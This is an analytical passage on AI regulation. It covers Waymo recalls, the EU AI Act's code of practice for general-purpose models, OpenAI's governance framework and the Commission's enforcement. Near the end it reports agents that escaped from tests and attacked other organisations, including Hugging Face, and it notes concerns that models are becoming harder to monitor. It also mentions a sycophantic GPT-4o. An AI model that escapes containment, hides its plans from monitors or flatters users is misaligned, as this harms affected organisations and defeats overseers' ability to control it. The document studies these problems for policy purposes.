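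Relying on recalls is dangerous, though, because the software was in effect tested around children on their way to school. The school bus rule is old and clear, and compliance is easy to test on a closed track with a real bus and a dummy child. A regulator could require the same test for every software release, and companies could run most of it automatically in simulation. Requiring approval before release also puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the recall system, NHTSA had to collect incidents and send questions, and the cars kept driving during the almost one year it took after the fix to open a query into whether the fix was adequate.

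Neither system can directly measure a very rare failure in advance, because of the 3/*n* bound. Approval is more useful against known hazards, while monitoring with recalls is better suited to those that appear in service. The British Act provides for both, since the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. California, which requires a permit for driverless cars, used a similar power in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars drove into construction zones.

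Austin lacked a temporary restriction on Waymo's cars while the company and NHTSA found out whether the fix worked. Waymo has used one elsewhere. During a recall over construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it understood the causes, began updating its cars on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). The restriction kept its cars away from the hazard while it lasted, though the incidents behind California's ban suggest that Waymo may have returned too soon.

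The Austin district's demand would have disrupted much of Waymo's service, because it covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. A narrower restriction could have kept the cars off streets with bus stops only at the times when buses use them. Waymo could then have lifted it street by street as it gathered evidence of safe encounters with buses elsewhere.

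## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm from a model's advanced abilities. Developers must work out the dangers themselves because there is no easily checked rule for how persuasive a chatbot may be or how much it may help a hacker, as there is for a driverless car passing a stopped school bus.

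*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to match safeguards to a system's specific failure modes. The code covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Samwald and colleagues led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter as independent experts. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

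The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

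### Harmful manipulation, step by step

Each step of the code combines a fixed duty with a choice that the provider makes:

| Step | Fixed duty | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Always include four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic |
| Write scenarios | Describe how each risk could lead to harm | How many scenarios, and how detailed |
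| Evaluate the model | Run rigorous tests that draw out its full ability, usually with independent outsiders | Which tests |
| Estimate the risk | Estimate both probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or a word such as "moderate" |
| Decide whether it is acceptable | For the four risks above, define measurable tiers of capability, including one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins, and what is acceptable |
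| Choose safeguards | Make them robust enough to withstand attack | Which safeguards |
| Report | Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release | How to justify the decision |

The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

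Whether the code covers a particular failure can depend on the provider's choices. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or in people who make high-stakes decisions. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably fall outside this definition, because nobody was using it to pursue a strategy. A provider might still treat sycophancy as a risk to public mental health, which the code gives as an example to consider, but it would have to decide for itself that the risk was systemic.

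Suppose a provider writes only one scenario, in which a foreign group opens 5,000 accounts in the month before a referendum and uses the model to pose as local residents in private conversations with voters, adapting its arguments to each voter. This scenario is reasonable, but a provider that tested only this one would not test whether the model could manipulate a minister's adviser.

To test the model, the provider could then ask volunteers how they would vote, let some of them talk to the model, give the others a leaflet, and ask again later. If the leaflet changes one vote in 100 and the model changes two, the provider would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The code includes both human studies and simulations among its examples of suitable methods. Having a second model play the voter would cost much less than a human study, but it cannot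 show how often real people change their minds.

The risk depends heavily on how many conversations the group can hold before somebody notices, which even a good test of persuasiveness on volunteers cannot measure. In a referendum with ten million votes and a margin of one percentage point, the group would have to change just over 50,000 votes, since each changed vote moves the margin by two. If two in 100 conversations change a vote, that takes about 2.5 million conversations.

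Next, the provider defines its tiers. It might choose these:

1. The model is no more persuasive than a leaflet.
2. It is as persuasive as a trained canvasser.
3. It is more persuasive than a canvasser and can run a whole campaign without human help.

Each provider decides which risk tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and how large a safety margin to leave for weak tests or safeguards that fail, so limits can differ between providers. British safety law requires comparing each risk with the cost of reducing it, whereas the code only requires the provider to justify its own criteria. The provider may then go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under those criteria, and must otherwise withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary.

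Training the model to refuse would be a poor safeguard in the referendum scenario, because an honest campaign also wants persuasive messages for undecided voters. Identity checks and monitoring for groups of accounts that behave alike would suit it better. The code requires providers to monitor a model after release but lets them choose the methods. It lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, not a requirement.

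The code's security rules are more specific. For example, they call for at least 256-bit encryption of a model's unreleased weights where appropriate, though a provider may use another measure that achieves the same objective. Encryption makes the model harder to steal, but it doesn't prevent a paying customer from using the model to deceive voters.

The Model Report that a provider sends to the AI Office resembles a safety case. The provider must argue that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The provider must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions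 that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary.

After a provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A manipulated referendum would probably fall into the last group, but the provider might not learn of its model's involvement until long after the vote, if at all.

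### OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the code. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The upper two cyber tiers closely match the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

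It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. It thinks monitoring after release may be a better defence against influence operations than evaluating the model beforehand.

The referendum example partly supports OpenAI, because only monitoring could reveal that 5,000 accounts belonged to one group. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and voters cannot change their votes after the count. The code also requires an estimate and measurable tiers for all four risks, and allows other criteria only for other risks. Read literally, these requirements are not met by the public document. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may contain more, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is following the code.

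The public framework is also weaker than the code on outside evaluators. The code requires them unless the new model is as safe as one already assessed, or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. It has hired outside testers for some of its models, including Irregular for Astra, but the framework does not specify when it must.

The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if, for example, the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The threshold in the Preparedness Framework is far higher, so the legal framework covers many smaller disasters that the Preparedness Framework does not.

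California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the law. Developers have to describe how they use outside evaluators, a weaker duty than the code's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for systems with sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Under Article 9, which works much like the code, the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopts measures aimed at those risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

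Articles 10 to 15 then apply to every high-risk system, whatever its provider found under Article 9:

- Article 10 sets requirements for the quality of training and test data.
- Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs.
- Article 13 requires clear instructions for whoever uses the system.
- Article 14 requires human oversight.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

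Human oversight and accuracy were also the two items on the checklist that failed to catch the hospital chatbot's unit errors. The Act's versions are better because they have to suit the system and its use. Article 14 also calls for providers to address people's tendency to trust machines too readily. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, the article normally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A similar rule might have stopped the Waymo that passed a school bus because of one remote assistant's mistaken answer.

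Words such as "appropriate" still leave a provider unsure what will satisfy an inspector. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to remove that uncertainty. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. The code of practice gives providers no such presumption.

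CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards, missed their original deadline in 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the duty on certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights also begins on 2 December 2027.

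Fixed requirements do not always bring independent checks either. Under the Act, providers of most systems in sensitive uses assess their own compliance. An employer that buys software to rank applicants may therefore rely on the seller's declaration, much as the public relies on OpenAI's account of its tiers.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, runs internal audits and corrects problems. The certificate shows that these processes exist and that the auditor found people following them.

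Certification does not show that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on how persuasive a chatbot may be or how often it may give a wrong dose, so two certified companies could accept very different risks. Haddon-Cave complained that military auditors checked the process and not the argument, and the same complaint applies here.

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard mainly helps an organisation reach its own objectives for AI, while the Act is meant to protect other people. OpenAI says ISO 42001 informs its approach to risk, which is a weaker claim than claiming to be certified.

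### The Commission's first use of its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Those with the most capable models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk.

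If a provider's information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

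On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, short reporting deadlines will not help much, because they start only when the company finds out about an incident.

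According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The second question is useful because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring. If a model's written reasoning stops revealing its plans, the same monitoring system could provide much less protection.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers attacks by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests, not serving customers. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and lists sandboxes among its security measures, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the Act does not apply to such tests, Europe's rules would be weakest at the stage when developers know least about how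 a new model behaves.

### When a fixed rule works better

Fixed rules suit some harms, such as AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The EU's ban on these systems took effect on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a provider that breaks the rules on systemic risk.

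An inspector can apply the rule against apps that digitally undress people in photographs without reading the developer's risk assessment. The same test applies to every app, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The rule still needs interpretation, so the Commission has published draft guidelines on how it applies.

Fixed requirements suit well-understood failures that recur in many products. Every developer has weights that someone might steal, and encryption protects all of them in much the same way. A small company can follow a fixed requirement without hiring a team to model the threat, and customers can use it to compare products.

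Prescriptive rules work badly when nobody yet knows what to require. If a regulator had mandated a specific cyber test in 2024, it would quite possibly have chosen capture-the-flag challenges, the usual measure at the time. Companies would then have had to keep running them even after OpenAI had retired them as too easy.

Standards also take years to agree on. More than two years will pass between the first draft standard for high-risk systems and when most of the high-risk rules apply. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete would double five or six times in that period. The code can adapt faster because it requires state-of-the-art methods without naming them, and providers must revise their frameworks when circumstances change.

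That flexibility also means a provider could choose a test its model is likely to pass, or raise a threshold after a bad result. The code limits this by requiring the provider to have its framework in place at least two weeks before release and to record every later change. The AI Office could therefore see that a threshold had changed, but it would still need the expertise to judge whether the change was justified.

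### Are companies writing their own rules?

MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticises how much an earlier draft of the code left to providers. Its main example is election interference, where providers would have had considerable freedom to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to count. The analysis calls it risky to leave such an important question to a code of practice. The final version still lets each provider define its own risk tiers, and OpenAI has not published any for manipulation, so the criticism remains strong.

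In an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They support the code and want the Commission to enforce it fully, and they object more to unchecked claims than to tailored safeguards.

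Letting companies write the first version can reasonably be defended, because they know their models better than any regulator does and can test them before anyone else has access. Independent experts also wrote the code that companies have to follow, including the four compulsory risks and the duty to stop if a risk is unacceptable. But the companies still write the rules for how much risk is too much.

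According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen sees a clear danger that competition will push some companies to release products they have not tested enough. A company under that pressure gains the most from a lenient threshold, so the regulator has to be able to challenge the threshold.

Common requirements could make that easier without replacing the tailored assessment. For manipulation, the AI Office could require every provider to run the same persuasion test on the same number of people, then use the results to rank the models. Each provider would still argue separately about how many people its product could reach and what its monitoring would catch. The European Commission is already developing common qualification requirements for outside evaluators. A fixed rule suits these qualifications because every provider needs competent,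 independent evaluators.

Checking the rest would take a lot of work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Pisonero Hernández reported on it for Agence Europe, before the enforcement powers began. If ten providers each sent four new or updated Model Reports a year, and the office repeated one evaluation per report for each of the four compulsory risks, it would run 160 evaluations a year. Under the code, 20 working days should be enough for most evaluations. Even with only one person on each, the work would take 3,200 working days a year, or about 15 full-time staff. That is more than a third of the safety team, not counting the time needed to investigate incidents or look for risks that providers left out.
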